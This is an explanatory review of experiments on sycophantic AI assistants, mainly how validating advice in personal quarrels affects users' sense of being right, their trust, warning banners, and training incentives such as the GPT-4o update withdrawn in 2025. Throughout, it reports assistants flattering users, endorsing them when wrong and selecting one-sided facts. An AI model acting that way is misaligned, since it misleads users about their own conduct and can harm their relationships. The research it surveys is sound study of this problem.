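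Other results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that affirmation has some effects of its own. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants and then rated the support it gave. The validating assistant scored higher on certainty, defined as confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). Criticism cannot explain this difference, because nobody in that study talked to a disapproving assistant. In the three-week trial, however, people using the validating assistant felt more certain of their own perspectives than people using a challenging one, but not significantly more than people using the neutral one. The two findings are compatible, because a person can be clearer about the next step without being surer of their view. The trial's measure is closer to perceived rightness, and it showed a significant difference only when the comparison was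 with an assistant that pushed back.

### How neutral was the neutral assistant?

All of these conclusions depend on the neutral assistant being neutral, which is hard to achieve because ordinary models tend to side with the user. To build their neutral assistant, Ibrahim and colleagues first had GPT-4o write a reply under instructions that did not mention any stance. A second call to a language model then removed any validating or affirming language, and participants saw only the edited version. The validating assistant needed just one set of instructions. The challenging assistant, used in two of the studies, started from the neutral one's instructions and added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

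All three assistants had the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. The researchers tested the assistants before the studies, had a language model evaluate a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how validating and how challenging their assistant had been. By these measures, the assistants behaved as intended.

Participants in the study with 391 people also noticed the difference, rating the validating assistant much higher than the neutral one on esteem support, which covers validation and recognition of a person's strengths (d = 0.73). They evidently did not find the neutral assistant equally validating, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues' explanation might suggest. They may still have heard some approval in its responses, since it could be less validating than the other assistant without being impartial.

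The edited reply may not have been impartial, because removing approving phrases does not add what the first draft left out. If that draft accepted the user's version of events and went on to practical suggestions, there might have been nothing to remove. Some implicit approval may therefore have survived, which would make the measured effect of affirmation too small.

Editing out the endorsement probably removed some warmth too, even though the assistants had the same instructions about tone. Participants rated the neutral assistant lower on emotional support, meaning understanding and care (d = 0.54). A user who describes a painful argument and gets a reply with no sympathy may take it as disapproval. The comparison would then overstate the effect of endorsing someone's conduct, because part of the difference would come from the neutral assistant's coldness.

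We can't tell which of these problems is larger, or whether they roughly cancel out. A better test might include two assistants that take no position on who was right, one warm and one reserved. If users responded similarly to both, warmth would be an unlikely explanation for any difference between the effects of these two assistants and those of the validating one.

### What a third group changed in other experiments

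Experiments on topics other than personal conflicts show how much a comparison group can change the conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people each make ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up.

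The ordinary chatbot favored arguments for whatever the user was leaning toward, yet it brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them together less. Neither chatbot significantly widened the gap compared with no chat, so the extra sycophancy mainly cancelled some of the benefit of getting advice. Without the no-chat group, the experiment would have seemed to show that sycophancy drives people toward more extreme choices. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on political attitudes, in which standard models had no effect, while models instructed to be openly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

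Ratings of the assistant itself show a similar pattern. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective version of a model with an ordinary version and two sycophantic ones, in discussions of everyday topics. On average, participants rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. But the ordinary version scored significantly higher than the objective one and did not differ significantly from either sycophantic one. Much of the gap between the sycophantic and objective versions therefore came from participants rating the objective version lower. However, the ordinary version may already have been flattering, so it can't be treated as a neutral baseline, just as the default GPT-4o couldn't have been in study 3.

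We can't tell from these experiments how much of the 1.04 points is due to the affirmation and how much to the criticism. Even a sycophantic chatbot can supply facts relevant to an investment decision, which may be why advice helped. In a family quarrel, the user usually has more information than the assistant.

### Replications, participants and models

There appears to be no published independent replication of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as of early December 2026. Their three experiments agree with one another, but the same team ran them all. The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is not a replication because it had no disapproving assistant. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, the original paper's first two authors, also co-authored both follow-ups, so even the comparison with a neutral assistant does not come from an outside group.

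An outside team could replicate the work using the full instructions for both assistants, which are in the preprint, and the data, code and materials that Cheng and colleagues have made public. They withheld the study 3 conversations for privacy but offer them on request. A replication that added a neutral assistant and a group with no chat would be far more useful than an exact copy.

The participants in all of these conflict experiments were US adults recruited through Prolific. In study 3, their average age was about 36, and roughly three quarters identified as white. Cheng and colleagues caution that the results probably reflect American norms. Expectations about who should apologize, and how readily, vary between cultures, and people's reactions to an assistant that tells them they were wrong might vary too. Paid participants may also differ from people who seek out an assistant in the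 middle of an argument. They recalled a conflict as part of a survey, and many may not have wanted advice about it.

The experiments also relied on a single model, GPT-4o, to write the validating, disapproving and neutral replies. Both follow-ups used the November 2024 version. Newer models may argue more persuasively for whichever side they take, which could increase the effect of affirmation, criticism or both. They may also disagree more tactfully. If people accept tactful criticism more readily, the gap between approval and disapproval could grow even if validation had no more influence than before.

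## Why does agreement sway people, and does a warning protect them?

Nobody has yet established why validating advice changes how people judge their own conduct. The most plausible explanation is that they treat an assistant's approval as an impartial judgment, even though the assistant would have approved of almost anyone. The evidence for this comes mainly from other domains, and from one correlation that has another possible explanation. It is also unclear whether warnings help. Users trust a chatbot slightly less after reading that it may validate them when they are wrong, but the experiment that tested such warnings on personal conflicts was too imprecise to show whether the warnings also make users less sure that they are right.

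### Attention to the other person

Cheng and colleagues suggest that validation narrows users' attention. They base this on the study 3 chats, where the validating assistant rarely raised the other person's perspective and mentioned that person less often than the disapproving assistant did. GPT-4o labeled the replies for both features, and its labels seem reliable. Two experts each checked 100 replies per label and agreed with each other about 85% of the time and with GPT-4o at least as often.

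But the labels describe what the assistant wrote, and participants may have been thinking about something else. An assistant that has to argue that someone behaved unacceptably will usually explain how the other person was hurt, so its stance and its attention to that person vary together. Cheng and colleagues did not separate the two, which they could have done with an assistant that approves of the user's conduct while describing the other side. They cite earlier research on mindfulness meditation in which self-focused states of mind made people less willing to make amends. That makes a similar effect from chatbots plausible but does not demonstrate it.

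The best evidence against this explanation is that Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in perspective-taking between users of a validating assistant and users of a neutral one. In their three-week trial, the validating assistant's advice was less prosocial and more self-focused than that of the neutral and challenging assistants. So there is good evidence that validating assistants write less about the absent person, but little evidence that users then think less about that person. Users can presumably recall the point of view of someone they know well without help.

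### The appearance of impartiality

In study 2b, participants also rated how objective the adviser seemed, and validation had a larger effect on those who gave higher ratings. Each additional unit of perceived objectivity widened the gap in perceived rightness by 0.72 points and the gap in repair intention by 0.52, which are large increases compared with the study's average gaps of 1.53 and 1.03.

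However, Cheng and colleagues measured how objective the adviser seemed to participants but did not vary it. People may call an adviser objective because they agree with it. Participants who found the adviser convincing would rate it as fair, whether its approval had made them feel in the right or its criticism had made them feel in the wrong. The gap between the two groups in how right they felt would then be widest among people who gave high ratings, even if seeming objective had no influence on anyone. Researchers could settle this by randomly telling some participants that the adviser had no stake in the matter and others that its maker had built it to please.

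Participants did not seem to notice whether the assistant was on their side. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote down their impressions after the study 3 chats. Of those who had talked to the validating assistant, 7% described it as objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one, and the difference was not significant. One participant praised the validating assistant for "helpful guidance free from bias". But this count includes only remarks that people volunteered, so it is weak evidence of what the other nine in ten thought.

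### Treating approval as evidence

If people see an assistant as impartial, they have good reason to be swayed by it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Under this rule, evidence supports a belief to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the belief is true than if it is false. A mistaken idea of how the assistant chooses its replies is enough to mislead such a user, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

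The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A user thinks there is a 50% chance that they were in the right in a quarrel. They believe that the assistant says "you were right" to 80% of people who were in the right and to 20% of people who were in the wrong. The assistant says it to them. By Bayes' rule, their probability of being in the right becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

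Suppose the assistant actually says it to 90% of people in the right and 85% of people in the wrong. The reply then justifies only

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The user has moved 30 percentage points when the evidence justified about one. Repetition makes the error worse, as the table shows for a user who treats every approving reply as an independent judgment.

| Approving replies | What the user concludes | What the replies justify, if independent |
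|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% |
| 2 | 94% | 53% |
| 3 | 98% | 54% |

Replies within one conversation are not really independent, because an assistant that has taken a side tends to keep it. The figures in the last column are therefore too favorable.

The assistant in this example criticizes 10% of people who are in the right and 15% of those in the wrong. A user who knows this and is 50% confident of being in the right should drop to 40% after criticism but rise only one point after approval, because criticism from such an assistant is rarer and therefore more informative. If participants in study 3 had learned from everyday use that chatbots approve of nearly everything, most of the gap between the groups would come from the one that heard disapproval.

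Batista and Griffiths's own model is more general. Their user holds several hypotheses, picks one with a probability that matches how likely it seems, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot answers with examples from the world as it is, and the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples of what the user would see if the hypothesis were true, which the user takes for independent evidence. The average belief across many users stays the same, but each user becomes surer of whatever they proposed. A group that starts at 60–40 between two explanations will still average 60–40 afterwards, but some members will be nearly certain of one explanation and the rest nearly certain of the other.

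In a test of this, 557 people tried to solve a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another example from GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, or 2-8-14, which rules the guess out.

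| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group used a chatbot told to validate participants enthusiastically but given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. Flattery therefore did no more visible harm here than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery, since the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. Most of the differences in confidence arose because people who saw contradicting examples became much less sure, while those who talked to the ordinary chatbot gained only about five points.

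The puzzle has a right answer, and no one's feelings depend on it. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the same process may not operate where people have deep-seated beliefs, which could be harder to shift. A quarrel also differs because the user supplies nearly all the facts, while the assistant contributes arguments and a verdict. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result in moral reasoning, a trade-off between confidence and competence when people deliberate with AI.

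### Do users already discount flattery?

The Bayesian account assumes that users don't realize the assistant favors their side, but many may. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic decisions, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning. The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and it moved people away less.

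Conlon and Schwardmann explain both results with a model in which users expect some flattery and discount it. Flattery misleads them only when it exceeds what they expect, as it does for people who don't know to expect any. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than less frequent users did, which fits the model if experience teaches users to discount the approval and focus on the information.

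In terms of the quarrel example, these users behave more like someone who knows the true rates are 90% and 85% than someone who thinks they are 80% and 20%. It is uncertain whether the same holds for personal conflicts. People choosing an investment can check an argument against figures on the screen, whereas people judging their own behavior have little to check it against and more reason to want the approval to be sincere. But the validating assistant in study 3 endorsed users about as often as ordinary products did, so regular users of those products had at least had a chance to learn how informative its approval was.

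### Feeling understood or hearing one side

Validation might also sway people through emotion, if feeling understood and cared for leads them to adopt the adviser's view. Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood partly explained why people grew more inclined to consult a validating assistant over three weeks. But that result concerns whom people turn to for advice, and doesn't show that feeling understood makes them surer they were right.

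The strongest evidence comes from politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a challenging one did the opposite. Participants regarded the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. After talking to the validating chatbot, they also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

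The design avoids two weaknesses of study 3. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, an article by Hedrih (2026) on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that participants in the first experiment rated their views on gun control before and after the chat. One group discussed cats and dogs instead, which provides a baseline without political persuasion. The second experiment repeated the procedure with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Since standard models did not have this effect, the results mainly show what deliberately one-sided models can do.

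In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues divided the validating and challenging chatbots into versions that presented facts and versions that only agreed or disagreed. The one-sided selection of facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found no sign that flattery made critical information easier to accept. People moved further from their initial leaning when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed it.

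If this carries over to quarrels, validating advice does harm mainly by leaving out the other person's side, and sympathy is mostly harmless. An assistant could then acknowledge that a user feels hurt without making them more certain that they behaved well. But a quarrel offers few facts of the kind that bear on gun control. When someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, "you did nothing wrong" may be the main thing they learn from the reply. An experiment on real conflicts would need one assistant that only sympathizes and another that only argues the user's case.

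### Neutral wording and labels of authorship

Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between the friendly and plain replies in study 2a, though the plain ones should have had less if warmth were what persuades people. This result rules out neutral wording as a remedy, but the study could have missed small differences. Judging from the published confidence intervals, it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a change of about a fifth in the effect on perceived rightness, or about a third in the effect on repair intention. A friendly tone is also a crude way of making people feel understood. The plain reply to the Christmas post already told the user not to feel guilty, which may be as much understanding as most readers want.

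In study 2b, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted its author considerably more than those who believed an AI had, by 1.09 points on moral trust and 0.56 on performance trust. But the reply's influence on participants' judgments did not differ detectably between the two groups. Cheng and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI authorship does not make the advice less persuasive.

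The study compared an AI label with a false human label, and no group read a reply without a label. The finding still counts against the idea that trust explains the influence of validating advice, because trust rose by a whole point without a detectable increase in influence. Impartiality may matter more than this general kind of trust, since a friend can be honest and considerate but thoroughly partisan.

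### Warning banners

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warning labels that, unlike these manipulations, told people what was wrong with the advice. All 2,610 participants talked to the same validating assistant, but they were randomly assigned to one of four versions of the chat window. One version had no banner, and another had a basic notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The impact banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

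The basic notice had no detectable effect on any outcome, which is unsurprising because participants presumably knew they were talking to an AI. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, however, recent legislative proposals focus on this kind of notice. The two explicit warnings had small effects on how people saw the assistant. Moral trust fell by a Cohen's d of 0.18 with the sycophancy banner and 0.16 with the impact banner, and performance trust and perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either banner.

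Ibrahim and colleagues then conclude that none of the labels made users less susceptible to the advice. They had decided in advance that a result would support "no meaningful effect" only if its 95% confidence interval excluded protective effects of d = 0.15 or larger. A protective effect means lower perceived rightness or higher repair intention than without a banner. The table applies this criterion to their results.

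| Outcome and banner | Effect (d) | 95% interval | Largest protective effect in the interval | Result by the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness, basic | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | 0.15 | On the boundary |
| Perceived rightness, sycophancy | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Perceived rightness, impact | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Repair intention, basic | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | 0.14 | No meaningful effect |
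| Repair intention, sycophancy | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Repair intention, impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | 0.09 | No meaningful effect |

Only two of the six comparisons clearly meet the standard, both for repair intention. For perceived rightness, the results for the two explicit warnings are compatible with no effect, and also with a protective effect larger than the one the researchers had defined as meaningful. Pooling these results would not resolve the uncertainty, since a rough calculation puts the combined effect at about −0.085, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.01.

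The paper's main conclusion, the contrast between perception and influence, is also weaker than it looks. The sycophancy banner reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11, a statistically significant drop, and perceived rightness by 0.08, which was not significant, but the two estimates are nearly the same size. Even if people's sense of being right depended entirely on how objective the assistant seemed, a 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity could lower perceived rightness by at most 0.11. The margin of error was also about 0.11, so the experiment could easily have missed the whole effect and is a weak test of whether apparent impartiality matters.

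For repair intention, d = 0.15 is a high threshold for a meaningful effect. The gap between the validating and disapproving assistants in study 3 was only about 0.3, so a banner could undo nearly half of it and still be classed as having no meaningful effect.

The experiment also didn't include a neutral assistant or a group with no chat. If the criticism caused most of the gap in study 3, the warning banners had little to correct and would seem to fail even if users took them seriously.

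Ibrahim and colleagues offer several reasons why a warning might not work. Users may accept that chatbots flatter people but assume they are the exception themselves. A warning may also make users rely more on the system by giving them a false sense that they understand it. Or the influence may be emotional. The banners left people feeling just as understood, validated and cared for as before, which is consistent with an emotional explanation but doesn't show that those feelings caused the influence. The researchers also cite older marketing research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

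Even perfectly rational users might get only partial protection from a warning. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot either reports a randomly chosen relevant fact or picks the reply that best supports the opinion. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

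When the user assumed the chatbot was impartial, this became more common as the share of sycophantic replies grew, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. It happened far less often when the user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how much from its replies. But it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above that range, the user could easily spot the sycophancy.

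Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced false certainty among unsuspecting users but did not eliminate it. Among informed users, the truthful sycophantic chatbot was more misleading than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truths are harder to recognize as flattery. This matters for quarrels because an assistant can take the user's side without saying anything false, by leaving out how the other person might have felt.

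These simulations concern near-certainty after long conversations, so they cannot predict how much a banner would affect an eight-turn chat. They also assume a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies. A person who reads a one-line banner knows much less, and still has to work out whether the chatbot's approval was deserved in this case. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the assistants instead, for example by having them present several perspectives or ask questions before validating anything. Their experiment did not test either change.

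## Why do people trust validating assistants and want to use them again?

People who have just received validating advice rate the assistant as better, more trustworthy and more worth using again than people who have just received criticism do. When people can try several assistants, slightly more than half prefer the validating one, and they tend to say this is because it understood them best. It is less certain that they would use it more often, because the experiments recorded only what people said they would do.

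### Ratings after one exchange

Participants in the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the adviser as well as their own conduct. On average, they rated the quality of validating replies 9 to 15% higher than that of disapproving ones, and their intention to use the adviser again was 13% higher after validating replies.

The trust questions came from an established questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. It has separate scores for performance trust and moral trust, which can differ. For example, a customer might think a car dealer knows a lot about cars but doubt the dealer's honesty. Performance trust was 6 to 8% higher after validation, and moral trust was 6 to 9% higher.

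| Rating of the adviser | Study 2a (imagined) | Study 2b (imagined) | Study 3 (real) | Approximate Cohen's d, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 | 0.3 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 | 0.3 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 | 0.3 |
| Return intention | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 | 0.3 |

The table shows the differences between validation and disapproval in scale points. All are statistically significant, and d is estimated as it was for the earlier results. In real quarrels, validation affected these ratings about as much as it affected people's intention to repair the relationship, and about half as much as it affected how right they thought they were.

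The percentages also imply that people thought fairly well of the assistant that criticized them. In study 3, the 0.43-point gap in performance trust was at most about 8% of the disapproving assistant's score, so that score must have been above 5 out of 7. Return intention averaged about 5.3 out of 7 after validation and 4.7 after eight rounds of criticism, so the typical participant leaned toward using even the critical assistant again.

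Cheng and colleagues offer two reasons why people might trust an assistant that approves of them. People like to see themselves as generous and honorable, so they value conversations that support this view. Earlier research also found that people judge an algorithm to be fairer when it decides in their favor. But people may trust approval even when vanity plays no part. Someone who is already fairly confident of having behaved well has some reason to think that an adviser who agrees has better judgment than one who doesn't. In a quarrel, however, the user is judging the adviser against their own opinion of how they behaved, not an independent standard.

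Few people in study 3 volunteered that their assistant was "objective," "fair," or "honest," and they said so about the disapproving assistant about as often as the validating one. Cheng and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they write that participants "frequently" described the validating assistant this way. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". If so, they may know this about chatbots in general without recognizing it in the conversation they are having.

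Trust and the wish to return don't always go together. In study 2b, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted its author more (by 1.09 points on moral trust) than those who believed an AI had. They also rated the reply 0.64 points higher in quality and were 0.67 points more inclined to return, though the reply's influence on their judgments did not detectably differ. Validation had a smaller effect than believed authorship on moral trust (0.68 points) but a larger one on the intention to return (0.96 points). If the two effects simply add up, participants would have placed less moral trust in an approving AI than in a critical person, yet been at least as ready to return to the AI. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of this.

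### A choice between three assistants

Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral assistant, so we can't tell from their results whether approval raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to an answer by having people compare a validating, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Each of 500 participants described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it with each assistant for three turns. The assistants appeared in random order, labeled only as Models A, B and C. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

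Given three assistants to choose from, 54.6% of people chose the validating one, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. The published test statistic implies that 25% chose one of the other two and 20% chose the other, but it doesn't show which was more popular. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference. A dislike of criticism can't fully explain this result, because the neutral assistant criticized no one, yet at least twice as many people chose the validating one. Still, 45% of people preferred an assistant that did not take their side.

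Participants also gave reasons for their choice of assistant. Those who chose the validating assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

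Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people did not choose the validating assistant for the quality of its advice, because all three groups were about equally likely to cite the most useful advice as a reason. Usefulness therefore doesn't explain why some people chose validation and others didn't, but many of those who chose it may still have found the advice useful. The earlier study with 391 people supports the researchers' conclusion, since participants rated the validating and neutral assistants about equally for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). In the three-week trial, however, people found conversations with the validating assistant more helpful than those with either alternative, perhaps because they counted comfort as help.

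Two features of the choice experiment probably favored the validating assistant. The neutral assistant's edited replies were probably colder, so some people may have chosen the validating assistant for its warmth rather than its endorsement. The conversations also lasted only three turns, and while agreement is pleasant immediately, people may need longer to see the value of a good objection.

### More thought, less enjoyment

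In a paper published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart ask whether AI itself makes people think less carefully or whether people's taste for approval has shaped AI to do so. Their experiment suggests that people give something up when they pick the more pleasant assistant. Lee (2026) summarizes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), a Korean blog post written with the help of AI, but gives no effect sizes.

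According to Lee, 438 participants each picked a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model in its default form. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart interpret this as greater cognitive engagement, meaning more effort to reason through the problem.

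Longer messages are weak evidence of better thinking, because people whose views are challenged have more to explain and defend. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision. But the results suggest that how much people enjoy a conversation is a poor guide to how much it made them think. The political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* suggest something similar, since validation there mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat.

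People liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, and their enjoyment of the conversation and engagement were also similar. This suggests that users don't need to look for a validating assistant, because they already have something close to one. There may still be a modest difference between the two, though. With 438 people split evenly among three chatbots, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between any two of them, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

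### When flattery lowers trust

Agreement can also make people suspicious, particularly when it comes with praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then shifted to the participant's side, while the other two kept presenting benefits and drawbacks. In each pair, one version added praise such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other was plain and professional.

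Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more authentic. The items included whether it was "pretending something just to please its users".

| | Shifted to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

An assistant that shifted to the user's view seemed less authentic if it also praised the user and more authentic if it didn't. Sun and Wang used a statistical model to estimate that, through this effect on authenticity, agreement lowered trust when it came with praise and raised it when it didn't. One explanation they consider is that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but question motives when several come together. Praise also had a separate, positive effect on trust because it made the assistant feel more like a person.

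This result is fragile. Judging by the published standard errors, neither difference in the table is statistically significant on its own, although the paper calls the one for the praising versions significant. Only the reversal between the two rows is significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.033). Participants also barely noticed the praise, rating the praising versions 4.97 for traits such as warmth and encouragement and the plain ones 4.81.

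However, study 2a by Cheng and colleagues contains a similar pattern that has attracted little attention. Validation raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was plainly worded, but by only 0.04 points when it sounded like a close friend. That 0.57-point difference is also only just significant, but it comes from a different team and topic and a larger sample. If both results hold up, a company that removes its assistant's gushing tone but leaves the agreement in place could make validating advice more trusted.

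The suspicion may be weaker in conversations about quarrels. Sun and Wang's participants saw the assistant give a balanced view before it adopted theirs, so they could notice the change. When a user describes a family argument, the assistant has not yet taken a position, so there is no change to notice.

People can also lose trust when an assistant agrees with something false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with a language model, and one group's model agreed with factual errors. That group relied on the model only 58% of the times they could and trusted it less by the end, whereas trust rose in the comparison group. Users can notice a factual error during a task, but if an assistant wrongly tells them they weren't at fault in a quarrel, they may never find out unless the other person's reaction makes it obvious.

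### Saying they will return and returning

Return intention is a survey answer, and it might not predict use for several reasons. The next quarrel may be months away, and a half-point difference in ratings could have faded by then. Most people also use the same assistant for work, cooking and travel, and are unlikely to change products because one was blunt about a family quarrel. Participants had also just finished a paid conversation, so they gave up nothing by agreeing to another.

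None of the experiments on personal advice described here recorded whether people came back on their own. Cheng and colleagues asked about future use, as did Hall and Hart, and Sun and Wang measured "behavioral intention" with survey items. Ibrahim and colleagues observed which conversation people chose to continue, but no further conversation depended on that choice. *Flattering to Deceive* did measure actions, but only within a single task about facts, where agreement reduced reliance.

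The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to measuring continued use, because it followed people through twelve sessions. About 16% of those assigned to an assistant did not complete all twelve, and the rate did not differ significantly between the validating, neutral and challenging assistants. If being challenged had strongly put people off, more people in that group should have dropped out. But participants were paid for their time and received a $10 bonus for finishing, which would keep many people using an assistant they would otherwise have quit.

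A direct test would give people free access to different assistants for several months, pay them only for surveys, and count how often they brought personal problems to each one. AI companies can run such comparisons among their own users.

### Do user ratings push developers toward validation?

Cheng and colleagues argue on both technical and commercial grounds that users' preferences give developers a "perverse" incentive, because the validation that distorts users' judgment also attracts them.

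Companies typically have people compare or score an assistant's replies, train a second model to predict those judgments, and train the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people prefer validation, the assistant learns to validate, even if no one intends it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers concluded in 2024 that sycophancy is probably "driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". According to Lee, they found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences more often picked replies that matched the user's opinion, and sometimes picked a persuasive sycophantic reply over a correct one.

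A modest preference can have a large effect on training. The quality ratings in study 3 imply that a validating reply would outscore a disapproving one in about 59 of 100 random pairings. Training that maximized the expected score would then favor validation every time, unless another goal counteracted it. The people who score replies for a company are often strangers to the situation. Participants in vignette studies 2a and 2b were also strangers to the quarrel, and they still rated validating replies higher, although they had to imagine being the author.

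OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows this process in a product. The company released an update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to Lee, OpenAI's own analysis partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings tended to favor agreeable replies, and the new signal weakened an existing one that had limited sycophancy. The update is strong evidence that user ratings can push a model toward flattery. Its quick withdrawal is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a popular trait when it becomes embarrassing.

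The commercial argument is that companies have little reason to reduce behavior that keeps users coming back. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they propose that regulators require audits of a model's behavior before its release. Klem and Peters found that three of four assistants were more accommodating in their consumer versions, which fits this argument, though companies may have had other reasons for the instructions they gave those versions. The argument's weakest point is that no one has shown that validation makes people return more often.

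Developers have also reduced sycophancy despite these incentives. Anthropic reported halving the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance with Claude Opus 4.7, and UK AISI found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Lee describes a simulation in which Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut affirmations of the delusions by 73.8%, and also having them check their replies first increased the reduction to 77%. The simulation shows that the change is technically easy, but it involved no real users, so it doesn't show whether people would accept the change.

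Lee suggests letting users set how much an assistant pushes back. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because most people in their experiment chose validation even after trying the alternatives. But their participants had to judge the three assistants from their own impressions. People might choose differently if they were told that one option would take their side even when they were wrong, or if they were choosing before a decision that mattered to them rather than at the end of a short chat.

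## What do weeks of validating advice do to close relationships?

In a three-week trial, people who regularly discussed personal problems with a validating assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used a neutral one. They were also slightly more inclined to take these problems to the assistant rather than to friends and family. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people or how well understood they felt by them. The trial was the fourth of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, who describe it as the first long-term experimental evidence on sycophantic AI.

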